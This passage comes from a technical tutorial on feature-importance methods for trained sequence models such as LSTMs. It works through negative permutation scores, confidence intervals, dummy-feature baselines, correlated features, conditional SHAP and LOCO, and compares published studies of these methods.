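A large negative score usually has a different cause. Suppose a network learns to forecast electricity demand from winter data, when warmer weather means less heating, and gives temperature a weight of −0.5. In the summer test data, warmer weather means more air conditioning, and b is +0.2. With V = 1, the score is −0.2. Temperature is informative in both seasons, but the network uses it in the wrong direction on the summer data.

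Holding temperature at its mean would lower the summer loss by 0.45, and refitting its weight on summer data would lower the loss by 0.49. An analyst who drops temperature gets most of that improvement but loses a useful feature.

Data errors can have the same effect. If a time zone mistake shifts a feature with a strong daily cycle by twelve hours, its highs fall where its lows should be, and b changes sign. So a clearly negative score is a good reason to check the timestamps, units and scaling of the test data.

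The relation can also vary within a single test set. Montero and colleagues' LSTM predicted periods of unusually low carbon uptake better when everything older than about four days was scrambled, although it used a longer history the rest of the time. Computing b, or just the score, for each season or type of event shows whether a negative average comes from one part of the data.

### How often a useful feature scores below zero

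Small negative scores are often due to sampling error. For example, a feature might have a weight of 0.05 in a correct linear model. The feature's weighted history and the noise in the target both have a variance of 1, and the test set has 200 independent windows. The feature's true score is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

If ε is the noise in one window, one shuffle changes that window's squared error by

2w·ε·(S − S′) + w²·(S − S′)²

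The first term averages zero, but its standard deviation is about 0.14. Averaging over 200 windows gives a standard error of about 0.010, twice the true score. About three in ten measured scores will be negative, even though the feature is useful and the model uses it correctly.

More shuffles help only a little. Half of the variance comes from the shuffle and half from which windows are in the test set. Averaging over unlimited shuffles would remove the first half and lower the standard error to 2w/√n, where n is the number of windows. Here the standard error would be about 0.007, and about one score in four would still be negative.

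Föge and colleagues find that the variance splits in a similar way for random forests. One part shrinks as the dataset grows, and the other shrinks as the forest gets more trees, each with its own shuffle. They also prove that the scores approach a normal distribution, but the proof doesn't cover features with no effect, which are the ones most likely to score below zero. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) reports that the limited size of the evaluation set adds more variance to permutation scores than the limited number of shuffles does.

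With unlimited reshuffles, the true score divided by its standard error is w√n. This feature therefore needs 1,600 independent windows for its score to be two standard errors above zero, while a feature with a weight of 0.2 needs 100.

Overlapping windows carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If 200 overlapping windows are only as informative as 50 independent ones, the standard error doubles to 0.014, and more than a third of the scores will be negative no matter how many times the analyst reshuffles.

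### Intervals over windows, blocks and training runs

*Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (2019) calculates a confidence interval for the score from the differences in loss, where each difference is a window's scrambled loss minus its ordinary loss. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

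The losses have to be subtracted before the standard error is calculated, because both contain the same noise. In the example above, each average loss has a standard error of about 0.1. Treating the two as unrelated would give their difference a standard error of 0.14, which is fourteen times too large.

This formula assumes independent windows. If the windows overlap, you can cut the test period into blocks much longer than one window, average the loss differences within each block, and calculate the standard error from those averages. With ten blocks, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, because ten numbers give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the block averages differ widely and the negative ones are all in the same season, the relation has probably changed.

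An interval over windows describes only one trained network. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) separates this uncertainty from the variation between models from the same training procedure. It refits the model k times and calculates an interval for the mean score from the spread of the k scores. Variation between refits can be considerable for recurrent networks. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports unstable results from widely used explanation methods on several tasks, including forecasts of Norwegian electricity load, and counts retraining with a new random seed among the changes an explanation should withstand.

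Retraining doesn't replace the interval over windows. If ten networks all give the weak feature a small positive weight, and b happens to be negative in the one test set they share, all ten scores will be negative. Their agreement is weak evidence because all ten scores depend on the same chance sign of b.

When each refit uses a different random selection of the data, the training sets overlap, so the models resemble each other and the plain interval is too narrow. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package for feature importance, offers a correction by Nadeau and Bengio. The correction replaces the factor 1/k in the variance of the mean score, where k is the number of refits, with 1/k plus the ratio of test examples to training examples. With ten refits and a test set a quarter the size of the training set, this makes the interval 1.9 times as wide. If windows overlap, each split still needs the gap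 between training and test periods described earlier.

The p-value of Sood and Craven tests only whether scrambling raises the loss, so a harmful feature gets a p-value close to 1, as many useless features do. Counting the shuffles whose loss is no lower than the ordinary loss, instead of no higher, tests for harm. If all 50 shuffles lower the loss, this reversed p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Overlap also makes this p-value too small.

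### Comparing with features that cannot matter

A dummy feature unrelated to the target shows how large a permutation score can be by chance alone. The scikit-learn guide adds two such features, one numerical and one categorical, to Titanic passenger data. The dummy must be present during training, or the network will have no trained weights for it.

Independent random numbers make a poor dummy feature for a recurrent network because they largely cancel out in the hidden state, while the effects of a real feature that changes slowly accumulate. A fairer dummy is a copy of a real series, shifted in time by a long interval that is not a whole number of days or years. Several dummies are better than one because about half of them will score below zero.

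Some analysts instead use the most negative score among the real features to set the threshold for importance. *Predictive model of multiple emergency department visits among adults* treats the largest improvement from scrambling any variable as the measure of chance, and counts a variable as important only if its score is higher. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015), in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, object that this threshold depends on a single score and becomes more extreme as the number of variables grows. If chance scores are normally distributed around zero, the lowest of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below zero, and the lowest of a thousand about 3.2. The threshold is also valid only if the lowest score is due to chance. In the electricity example, the lowest score comes from the change of season,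 so the threshold would be 0.2 and could exclude useful features.

A more thorough approach estimates the whole distribution of scores that would occur by chance. *Permutation importance* (2010), by Altmann and colleagues, addressed the tendency of random forests to favour categorical variables with many categories. The method has three steps:

1. Shuffle the target, which breaks its link with every feature but leaves the features' relations to each other intact.
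2. Train a new model on the shuffled target and compute the importance scores.
3. Repeat this many times. A feature's p-value is the share of these scores that exceed its original one.

Altmann and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 repetitions if the analyst fits a normal or similar distribution to the scores. Each repetition tests all the features at once, but even 50 extra training runs are a lot for a large recurrent network. A later method by Hapfelmeier and Ulm, described by Janitza and colleagues, scrambles one variable at a time and used 400 forests per variable. Using that many for the seven Jena features would require 2,800 training runs.

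With time series, shifting the target by a long interval, as with the dummy feature, is better than shuffling it. Because no feature can predict the shifted or shuffled target, a network trained on it with early stopping may learn to predict a constant, and all its scores will then be close to zero. This makes the chance distribution too narrow, so a useless feature in the real network could pass the test.

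Janitza and colleagues avoid the retraining by using the negative scores. They reason that a useless variable is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the negative scores show one half of the chance distribution. They pool the negative and zero scores, then add a copy of each negative score with its sign reversed. A variable's p-value is the share of this pool that exceeds its score.

This works only if the scores that useless variables get by chance are symmetric. Random forests usually compute permutation scores on the examples that each tree did not train on, and those scores turned out to be skewed for useless variables. A symmetric alternative trains one forest on each half of the data, scores each forest on the other half, and averages the two scores. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* also describes this hold-out version as necessary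 for the test.

The method also needs many useless variables. Janitza and colleagues tested it on genetic datasets with 2,000 to 7,129 variables. A network with seven features might produce three negative scores, and mirroring them would give a chance distribution of only six values. If one of those scores came from a reversed relation like that of temperature, mirroring it would widen the chance distribution and hide important features.

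### Dropping a feature

If the interval for a negative score includes zero, the score is not a reason to drop the feature, though dropping it may still make sense if it is expensive to measure. If the interval is clearly below zero, the first step is to look for data errors and changed relationships, and to try retraining on more recent data with the feature kept in. If the score stays negative, the next step is to retrain without the feature, using several seeds, and compare the losses on windows that were not used to decide whether to remove it.

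An analyst who removes features with negative scores needs new test windows to measure the improvement. Suppose the network gives 20 useless, independent features a weight of 0.05 each, and about ten of them score below zero on 200 test windows. Setting those ten weights to zero lowers the loss by about 0.08 on the same windows but by only 0.025 on new ones. The reduction is larger on the original windows because the analyst chose the features that happened to increase the loss there.

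Negative scores on several features need even more careful interpretation. For example, suppose a network reads five identical sensors, each with a weighted history of variance 1, and the target equals this history plus noise. The network gives each sensor a weight of 0.26, so their total weight is 1.3 instead of 1, perhaps because the relation has weakened since training.

For any one sensor, the other four already contribute 1.04 times the shared history, so b is −0.04 and the score is −0.02. All five scores are therefore negative, but the network gets all its information about the target from these sensors, and scrambling them as a group raises the loss by 2.6.

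Removing one sensor brings the total weight down to 1.04 and almost eliminates the excess error. The remaining four sensors then score +0.11 each, without any retraining. An analyst who removed all five at once would have no information about the target. It is therefore safer to drop one feature, retrain, and recompute the scores before dropping another.

A positive score does not guarantee that dropping the feature would raise the loss, either. Fisher and colleagues fitted flexible models to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They trained on 500 defendants and tested on 2,873. Scrambling race and sex raised one model's loss by 9%, but a model retrained without them had a loss 6% lower than one trained with them.

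### Negative values in SHAP and SAGE

Mean absolute SHAP cannot be negative because it is an average of absolute values. In the linear network, it depends on the size of w, while the permutation score depends on both w and b. Temperature in the summer forecast has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 and a permutation score of −0.2, so it could rank first by SHAP and last by permutation importance.

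Mean absolute SHAP is never negative, so it has no negative scores to mirror into a chance distribution. *The revival of the Gini importance?* excludes an older importance measure for random forests from the mirroring test because that measure is also never negative. The comparison with dummy features still works for SHAP, but it shows only whether the network uses a feature more than it uses noise.

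A negative SHAP value means only that the feature lowers that one prediction compared with the background, which may make it more or less accurate. In the four-window example, x1 has negative SHAP values in windows B and D, where the target is 4. In window D it lowers the prediction from 6 to 3, so the squared error falls from 4 to 1. In window B it lowers the prediction from 4 to 3, so the squared error rises from 0 to 1.

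A negative SAGE value is closer to a negative permutation score because SAGE also measures loss. It means that restoring the feature raises the loss on average over all the orders in which features can be restored. A permutation score is measured only with all the other features intact, so the two can have opposite signs. The five sensors each have a permutation score of −0.02 but a SAGE value of +0.18 with marginal removal, because the first few sensors restored improve the prediction a lot.

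A feature can also have a positive permutation score when restoring it alone, one of the steps that SAGE averages, raises the loss. This happened for both near-copies in the simulation by Ewald and colleagues that produced the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. For this term alone, scrambling x1 raises the loss by about 0.26. Restoring x1 when everything else is missing also raises the loss, by about 0.13, because x2 is not there to cancel it.

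These negative values arise because the same fixed model has to predict with some of its inputs replaced. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) consider Shapley values that use the best possible predictor for each coalition of features. Adding a feature can then never raise the loss, because the best predictor could ignore it.

Even there, a positive Shapley value is not a reason to keep a feature. In their example, x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and only x3 affects the target directly. Their Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83 respectively, although a model that has x3 doesn't need x1 or x2. The best model given all three features gives x1 and x2 zero weight, so their permutation scores are exactly zero.

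## What to do when features are correlated or redundant

Correlated features cause two problems. If two sensors carry the same information, the network can still get it from one when an analyst scrambles the other. This effect, called substitution, makes the sensors' individual scores understate the value of the pair. Scrambling only one sensor also creates windows in which the two disagree in ways they never did in training, and the network's predictions for such windows may be meaningless. Each remedy handles one problem better than the other, and most change what the score measures.

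### How much single scores understate a pair

Suppose the small linear network gives both features the weight w, and their weighted histories S1 and S2 have variance 1 and correlation r. In a well-fitted model, the permutation score is twice the variance of whatever part of the prediction the analyst scrambles. Each feature alone therefore scores 2w². If the analyst takes both histories from the same donor window, the scrambled part is w(S1 + S2), which has a variance of w²(2 + 2r), so

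joint score = 4w²(1 + r)

The two single scores add up to 4w², which is 1/(1 + r) of the joint score. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, prove the general formula for any group of features with linear effects. The single scores add up to all of the joint score when the two features are independent, 53% of it when their correlation is 0.9, and half when they are identical. When the correlation is negative, they add up to more than the joint score, because the two contributions partly cancel in real windows.

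The gap grows with the number of copies. Three identical sensors with a weight of 1/3 each have permutation scores of 0.22, which add up to 0.67, but scrambling all three together gives a score of 2. An unrelated feature with a weight of 0.6 scores 0.72, so it would seem to matter more than the three sensors combined. The sensors' mean absolute SHAP values are 0.27 each and add up to 0.80, compared with 0.48 for the other feature. SHAP doesn't have this problem with identical copies because it divides the prediction among them without squaring each share.

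Retraining lets a correlated feature substitute more fully for a dropped one. Retraining without x1 raises the weight of x2 from w to w(1 + r), and the loss rises by only w²(1 − r²). Dropping both features raises the loss by 2w²(1 + r). The two single-feature LOCO scores therefore sum to a fraction 1 − r of the joint score, or 10% when the correlation r is 0.9.

### Windows that could not occur

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy as inputs. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Similarly, in a weather network, shuffling saturation vapour pressure, which depends only on temperature, could pair a January frost with a value from July.

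A linear model handles such windows sensibly, because each feature adds the same amount whatever the others are. A flexible model may not. Let x1 and x2 be identical sensors, let x3 be an independent feature, and suppose training has produced

f = x1 + x1(x1 − x2) + x3

The middle term is zero in every real window, so keeping it did not raise the training loss. Shuffling x2 makes it nonzero. If the features are standard normal and the target is x1 + x3 plus noise, x2 gets a permutation score of 4 and x3 a score of 2. SHAP with marginal removal also runs the model on mismatched sensor values, and gives x2 a mean absolute value of 0.48 and x3 a value of 0.80. Both methods credit x2 for a term that is always zero on real data, but permutation importance ranks x2 above x3 and SHAP ranks it below.

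Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features with known linear effects, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and small neural networks, permutation importance ranked those two above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. It did not do this with a linear model. They also trained 100 networks on similar data and found that the networks' predictions varied most where there was little or no data.

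This inflation does not always occur. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) used the same simulated design and found it in the random forest, but their neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. It is therefore worth checking how badly a given network extrapolates. Borgonovo and colleagues use a simple check, in which they plot the distribution of the predictions for shuffled inputs beside that for real inputs and look for a long tail.

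They also give an example of SHAP going badly wrong, using a regression with products of features that explained about 92% of the variance in Boston house values on test data. For one house, the model predicted a value of 6.0, but the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448, and the SHAP calculation included predictions as low as −1,000. An LSTM is unlikely to produce such large errors. Its hidden state always stays between −1 and 1, so a linear output layer limits how extreme the predictions can get, though they can still be wrong within those limits.

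### Groups

The simplest remedy is to permute correlated features together. Gregorutti and colleagues apply the same permutation to every feature in a group, which for windows means copying all the group's histories from one donor window. The features in the group then remain consistent with each other, and the model can't recover the information lost from one feature by using another in the group. For SHAP, the group becomes one player.

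Physical knowledge is the best guide to the groups. Correlations can supplement it, but in sequences the analyst has to look at more than one lag. The level of a river at an upstream gauge may reach a downstream gauge six hours later, so the readings at the same hour could correlate weakly even though the two histories are nearly the same. One workable procedure is:

1. Remove the daily and yearly cycles from each series, because almost any two weather series will otherwise correlate strongly at some lag.
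2. For each pair of features, compute the correlation at every lag shorter than the window and keep the largest absolute value.
3. Group features whose value exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. Require every pair in the group to pass, so that a chain of moderate correlations doesn't join features that have little to do with each other.
4. Repeat with other thresholds and see whether the ranking of the groups changes.

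Two slowly varying series can be highly correlated at one of many lags by chance, so running the same search on series shifted by several months is a useful check. The search will also miss nonlinear relations, such as that between a feature and its square, but a small model that predicts one feature's history from the other's can find them.

A lag also means the two features are not fully interchangeable. The last six readings of the upstream gauge describe water that has not yet reached the downstream one. These may be the most valuable readings in the window for a flood forecast, but a group score would hide this. Scrambling only those six readings gives them a separate score.

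Grouping also cannot rank the features within a group, and it does not remove correlation between groups. If the analyst keeps enlarging the groups to remove that correlation, most weather features will end up in one group, because they all follow the seasons.

Gregorutti and colleagues divide a group's score by its number of features when they compare groups of different sizes. This makes sense for their goal of selecting a small set of inputs. The undivided score is better for describing what a network relies on. Dividing the joint score of the three identical sensors by three would put them back below the feature with a weight of 0.6.

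### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces a feature's history with one that is plausible given the other features. Strobl and colleagues introduced it for random forests in 2008. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) describes how the method finds the features that correlate with the one of interest, divides their values into bins at the trees' split points, and shuffles the feature of interest only within each bin. A recurrent network has no split points, but an analyst can choose the bins, for example by taking replacement histories only from the same month and hour of the day. Matching on many features leaves too few windows in each bin, while widening the bins lets unrealistic combinations back in.

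Later methods use a regression instead. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, describe a version for tables, which extends to windows as follows:

1. Train a second model to predict the feature's history from the histories of the other features.
2. Subtract the predicted history from the real one in each window. This leaves a residual history, the part that the other features don't explain.
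3. Swap whole residual histories between windows, and add each to the predicted history of the window that receives it.
4. Run the original network on the result and compute the rise in loss.

The method requires one extra model per feature. It assumes that the residuals have the same distribution whatever values the other features take, which is true for normally distributed features but often false for others. With solar radiation, for example, the second model correctly predicts zero at midnight, but step 3 then adds a residual from a cloudy noon, which makes the radiation negative.

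Borgonovo and colleagues reduce this problem by converting each feature's values to ranks on a normal curve before the regression and converting them back afterwards, which keeps every value within the feature's observed range. They prove that the new data have the right distribution if the features are jointly normal after the conversion. Radiation would not meet that condition, so the new data could still include positive radiation at midnight.

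The quality of the second model affects the score. In the linear network, the score is 2w² times the variance of the residual, or 2w²(1 − r²) if the regression is correct. If the second model misses the relation between the features, too much variance remains in the residual and the score moves towards the ordinary permutation score. If it memorises its training windows, almost no variance remains and the score is too low, so the residuals should be computed on windows it was not trained on.

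Zhu and Apley object to the factor 1 − r² itself, arguing that conditional permutation severely understates the importance of correlated features. In the simulated example that Borgonovo and colleagues use, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the correct conditional score of each correlated feature from 0.167 to 0.033. An independent feature scores 0.044 and so ranks higher, although its weight in the model is half that of either correlated feature.

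Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether this is a distortion depends on the goal. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry overlapping information, so someone who wants to know what each adds beyond the other should discount both. The discount is inappropriate for predicting how the network will respond if one of two correlated sensors drifts away from the other, because the drift breaks the correlation that the discount relies on.

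The same factor makes it hard to detect the effect of unrealistic inputs by comparing ordinary and conditional scores. In the Boston data, the neural network's ordinary score for access to highways was about four times its conditional score, and Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that unrestricted permutation inflates the ordinary score. But a linear model that gives no strange outputs would show the same ratio if the feature had a correlation of 0.87 with the others. The plot of predictions is better evidence because it shows the strange outputs directly.

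### The dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP

SHAP can also remove features conditionally. The value of a coalition is then the average prediction over windows consistent with the feature histories in the coalition. This avoids impossible windows, but it can credit a feature the network never uses.

Suppose the prediction is w·x1, and x2 is a feature the model doesn't use but whose correlation with x1 is r. Adding x2 before x1 changes the expected value of x1 by r·x2, and so the expected prediction by w·r·x2. Adding it after x1 changes nothing. The conditional SHAP value of x2 is the average of these two changes, w·r·x2/2, while its marginal SHAP value is zero.

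With w = 1, r = 0.9 and an independent third feature with a weight of 0.5, the measures compare as follows:

| | x1, weight 1 | x2, unused | x3, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, marginal | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Permutation, conditional | 0.38 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |

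With marginal removal, permutation importance and SHAP rank the features identically, as they must for a linear model. With conditional removal, they disagree about the top feature because conditional permutation gives no credit for information that features share, while conditional SHAP divides that credit among them. Switching both methods to conditional removal can therefore create a disagreement.

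Janzing and colleagues, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), favour marginal removal because conditional removal can give credit to features the model doesn't use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same objection with two binary features. The model outputs the first, and the second agrees with it with some probability. If that probability is 0.9 and both features are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and conditional SHAP gives 0.2 of that to the second feature, which the model ignores. Defenders of conditional removal answer that marginal SHAP evaluates the model on data points that cannot exist.

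Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of SHAP method depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index even though it was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs. They say that if a company removes a sensitive attribute from its model, conditional SHAP can show that the model still depends on it through other features, although they acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations could do so too.

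Chen and colleagues then tested both versions on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their means and measured how much the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change that comes from setting that feature to its mean. In the second task, which was to find the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response, the conditional ranking found more of the true genes. The model was a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so it helped that conditional SHAP spreads credit across the group. They also found that marginal SHAP spreads the credit when the model is an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes during training.

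*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) derives values for linear models from what would happen if someone set a feature by hand. These values equal the marginal ones if the features correlate because of a common cause, and the conditional ones if each feature influences the other. Two roof sensors both respond to the air temperature, so marginal removal would be right for them. This approach requires the analyst to know the causes, which can't be determined from a correlation alone.

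Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) make a related argument about loss-based Shapley importance in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*. They consider a target equal to the product of Z and W plus noise, and a feature Q that is only a proxy for Z. Q adds nothing once Z and W are available, but it helps when W is available and Z isn't, so it gets a positive Shapley value, which they say "is not an error". If the correlation between Z and Q is 0.9, the Shapley values are 0.23 for Z, 0.64 for W and 0.14 for Q. An analyst who worries that the sensor for Z might fail would want to know about Q. Reyero Lobo and colleagues hold instead that a feature with no information of its own should score zero.

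Conditional SHAP is also much harder to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) identifies the need to estimate conditional expectations as its main disadvantage. With seven features, conditional permutation requires seven models of the inputs, while exact conditional SHAP requires a conditional distribution over whole histories for each of 126 coalitions. Errors in those distributions would be hard to distinguish from real effects. Marginal SHAP with correlated features grouped into single players is usually the better choice for explaining a trained recurrent network, because it gives no credit to groups that the network ignores and avoids the worst of the impossible windows.

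### Retraining without the feature

LOCO avoids unrealistic inputs because both networks receive only real windows. With seven features and five random seeds for each network, it takes 40 training runs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen choose the training settings once, with all the features present, and reuse them for every smaller model. This saves a lot of tuning, though the settings may suit the smaller models less well. Hooker and Mentch describe a variant that shuffles the feature in the training data before retraining, so the network keeps the same number of inputs.

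Under squared error, LOCO and conditional permutation measure the same thing. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that for the best possible model, the LOCO score is half the conditional permutation score, as in the table above. In practice, the choice depends on which extra model is easier to train well. LOCO needs one that predicts the target without the feature, and conditional permutation needs one that predicts the feature from the others.

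LOCO's main failure is that when one feature is dropped, the retrained model can use a correlated feature in its place. Thomas Altmann's simulations in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features* used four features with equal effects on the target. As the correlation between two of them rose to 0.99, their permutation scores in a random forest rose above those of the other two, while their LOCO scores fell to almost zero. Hooker and Mentch found something similar in bicycle rental data, where temperature ranked high by permutation but low after retraining, probably because the data also include the "feels-like" temperature. Dropping correlated features as a group, as well as one at a time, shows whether a low score means that the information is useless or only that another feature also carries it.

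Low LOCO scores are also hard to test for significance. *Semi-knockoffs* explains that when a feature has no information of its own, the variance of the loss differences shrinks to zero along with the score, which makes a standard t-test invalid. The same applies to conditional permutation. In place of the t-test, *Semi-knockoffs* uses regression to create two replacements for the feature, one from the other features and one from those features plus the target. If the feature has no information of its own, adding the target does not improve the replacement, and the network's losses on the two should follow the same distribution. A rank-based test checks whether they do. The guarantee is for independent examples, so overlapping windows would have to be thinned out first.

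For linear regression, Bladen and colleagues put the contrast between permutation and LOCO into closed formulas. The square root of the permutation score is |β| √(2V), as in the earlier derivation, where β is the feature's coefficient and V its variance. The full formula for LOCO, also as a square root, is

√(LOCO score) = |β| (1 − Δ) √(1 + c)

The formulas assume that the fitted coefficients equal the true ones and that all features are equally correlated. Each feature is the sum of its own independent normal variable and Δ times the sum of the other features' variables. With two features, a Δ of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.8, so Δ is not the correlation.

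The term c is the share of a dropped feature's coefficient that each remaining feature absorbs after retraining. Bladen and colleagues assume that this share is the same for every remaining feature. They conjectured the formula for c by working backwards from the relation they expected between LOCO and the t-statistic, and simulations agreed with it closely. The conjecture is correct, because c is the coefficient that each remaining feature gets in a regression that predicts the dropped one. With two features, c is their correlation.

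The square roots don't change a ranking, but they make the decline look smaller. With two features and β = 1, raising Δ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the square root of LOCO from 1 to 0.67 and LOCO itself from 1 to 0.45. The permutation score rises slightly over the same range, only because mixing the features increases their variance.

Bladen and colleagues say that their exact results would not hold for time series, though they expect the general trends to. In the small linear network, the permutation formula holds for whole histories, but the LOCO formula is less reliable because a retrained network can give the remaining readings new lag weights. It may therefore recover more of the lost information than we would expect from the correlation between the two old sums.

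### Newer scores for correlated features

Two recent methods are designed to avoid both impossible inputs and the shrinkage that comes with conditional removal. One is Zhu and Apley's path-based score, which moves a feature in small steps between neighbouring values, always starting from real examples, and records how the prediction changes. It then adds up these changes along paths through the data and takes the variance of the resulting curves. In a linear model the score is w²V whatever the correlation, and computing it doesn't require a second model. Its use for recurrent networks is limited because the method divides a feature's range into intervals, which works for a single reading, but a history of 120 readings has no such range.

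Du and colleagues' disentangled importance method converts the correlated features into independent latent variables and computes the importance of each one. It then assigns that importance back to the original features according to how strongly each varies with the latent variable. Two identical sensors can therefore both score high, whereas LOCO would give both zero. Du and colleagues stress that a high score does not mean a feature is indispensable.

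The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the latent variables. For example, two identical sensors, each with a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 1, each get a score of 1 if one latent variable is the shared reading and the other is unrelated noise. The symmetric construction that Du and colleagues use to recover a classical division of explained variance would give each sensor 0.5. Both results are valid, so anyone who reports such scores has to state the construction. The method is meant to measure the relation between the features and the outcome in the population, and it uses the trained model only to estimate that relation. It is therefore not designed to reveal faults peculiar to one network, such as the stray term x1(x1 − x2).

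## What comparisons on trained sequence models have found

Few published studies compute both permutation importance and SHAP on the same trained sequence model and compare the rankings. Those that do mostly find that the rankings agree, but often in settings where theory predicts agreement. The more careful experiments compare one of the two methods with a similar method, such as removing single inputs, and mainly show what happens when inputs are redundant.

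### Earlier studies of neighbouring methods

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained bidirectional LSTMs to predict which students would pass each of five online courses from 42 weekly measures of their behaviour. They explained the predictions for 100 students per course with five methods. Two were SHAP estimators, and a third was LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions for slightly altered inputs. The other two, DiCE and CEM, search for changes to a student's record that would alter or preserve the prediction.

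The SHAP estimators agreed closely with each other, and LIME differed most from the rest. In a plot of all the importance scores, the results clustered by method and not by course, so Swamy and colleagues concluded that the choice of method matters more than the course. Part of that clustering may occur because LIME gives high scores to a few cells and SHAP gives moderate scores to many, which would separate them in the plot even if they ranked the cells identically. Rank correlations ignore this difference in spread, and for a course on microcontrollers they were high for every pair of methods that did not include LIME.

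The study did not test permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values across examples. One of its SHAP estimators is called PermutationSHAP, but it permutes the order in which features join a coalition.

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested permutation, integrated gradients and ablation, which replaces an input instead of shuffling it. They did not test SHAP, and they compared each method only with itself. They placed a short series at three different positions in a larger frame of random noise and checked whether each method ranked the series' cells in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For permutation, the average tau on five datasets ranged from 0.48 to 0.94 with an LSTM, but only from 0.04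 to 0.15 with a transformer.

The LSTM's rankings were consistent mainly because the scores were concentrated on the last time steps. On the power demand data, where tau was 0.94, the top-ranked cells included at most 4% of the real series, compared with about 15% for cells picked at random. Balestra and colleagues do not report the networks' accuracy, so the LSTM may have learned little from the series, but the result still shows that a highly repeatable ranking can miss the data that matter.

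### Both rankings from one network

The most direct comparison comes from Hriez (2026), in *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting*. The hybrid model forecasts air temperatures at a server's inlet and outlet in a simulated data centre. A statistical model captures the linear patterns, and a GRU learns from that model's recent errors. In nine scenarios with different temperatures and workloads, the scores from SHAP, permutation importance and integrated gradients had Pearson correlations of 0.93 to 1.00. Their rankings also agreed closely, but their agreement with LIME varied.

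The inputs were past residuals of a single series, so the study compared time steps, not features. The small linear network gives almost the same result. With a = 0.5, ten time steps and independent readings, its permutation scores and mean absolute SHAP values have a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and rank the steps identically. But the newest step accounts for 75% of the permutation total and only 50% of the SHAP total. The two methods can therefore have a correlation of 0.93 or more and still lead to quite different conclusions about how far back in time the inputs affect the network's output.

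Valensky and Mohaghegh, in *Evaluating Transparency*, compared several features. They trained an LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN) and a decision tree on daily S&P 500 data from 1982 to 2023. The data had six columns: the opening, high, low, closing and adjusted closing prices, and the trading volume. They reported the permutation scores as shares of the total:

| Model | Highest permutation scores | Highest by SHAP |
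|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Adjusted close 24.8%, close 22.1%, low 21.0% | Adjusted close, close, low |
| CNN | Low 29.6%, close 29.4%, high 18.3% | Close |
| Decision tree | Adjusted close 88.6% | Close, low, adjusted close |

The two methods ranked all six features in the same order for the LSTM. For the CNN, they ranked different features first, but the permutation scores of the low and the close differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so another shuffle could easily reverse their order.

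The disagreement about the tree is much larger and harder to interpret. An adjusted close corrects a share price for dividends and splits. An index has neither, so the close and adjusted close columns are normally identical, and a tree can split on either one. The two methods also rank different things, since the SHAP ranking is for single days and the permutation ranking is for whole features. Valensky and Mohaghegh used the shap library's deep explainer for the LSTM and the CNN. It can give wrong values for LSTM layers, and they do not report checking the sum rule, so the agreement on the LSTM is weaker evidence than it looks.

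A correlation between methods is also hard to judge without knowing how closely one method's own rankings match when the data are resampled. *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP* (2025) reports this for SHAP on airline passenger numbers, though using boosted trees rather than a neural network. Permutation importance and SHAP largely agreed that the values from twelve months and one month earlier mattered, along with the season. The average rank correlation between SHAP rankings from resampled datasets was 0.78 when SHAP used a general background and 0.93 when the background took account of the season. If SHAP rankings correlate with each other at only 0.78, the same correlation between SHAP and permutation importance is not evidence that the methods differ.

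*Enhancing Psychologists' Understanding through Explainable Deep Learning Framework for ADHD Diagnosis* (2026) reports both permutation importance and SHAP for a combined LSTM and GRU classifier. It presents SHAP as overcoming a fundamental disadvantage of permutation importance, but SHAP cannot simply replace permutation importance because the two measure different things.

### Scores that belong to another model

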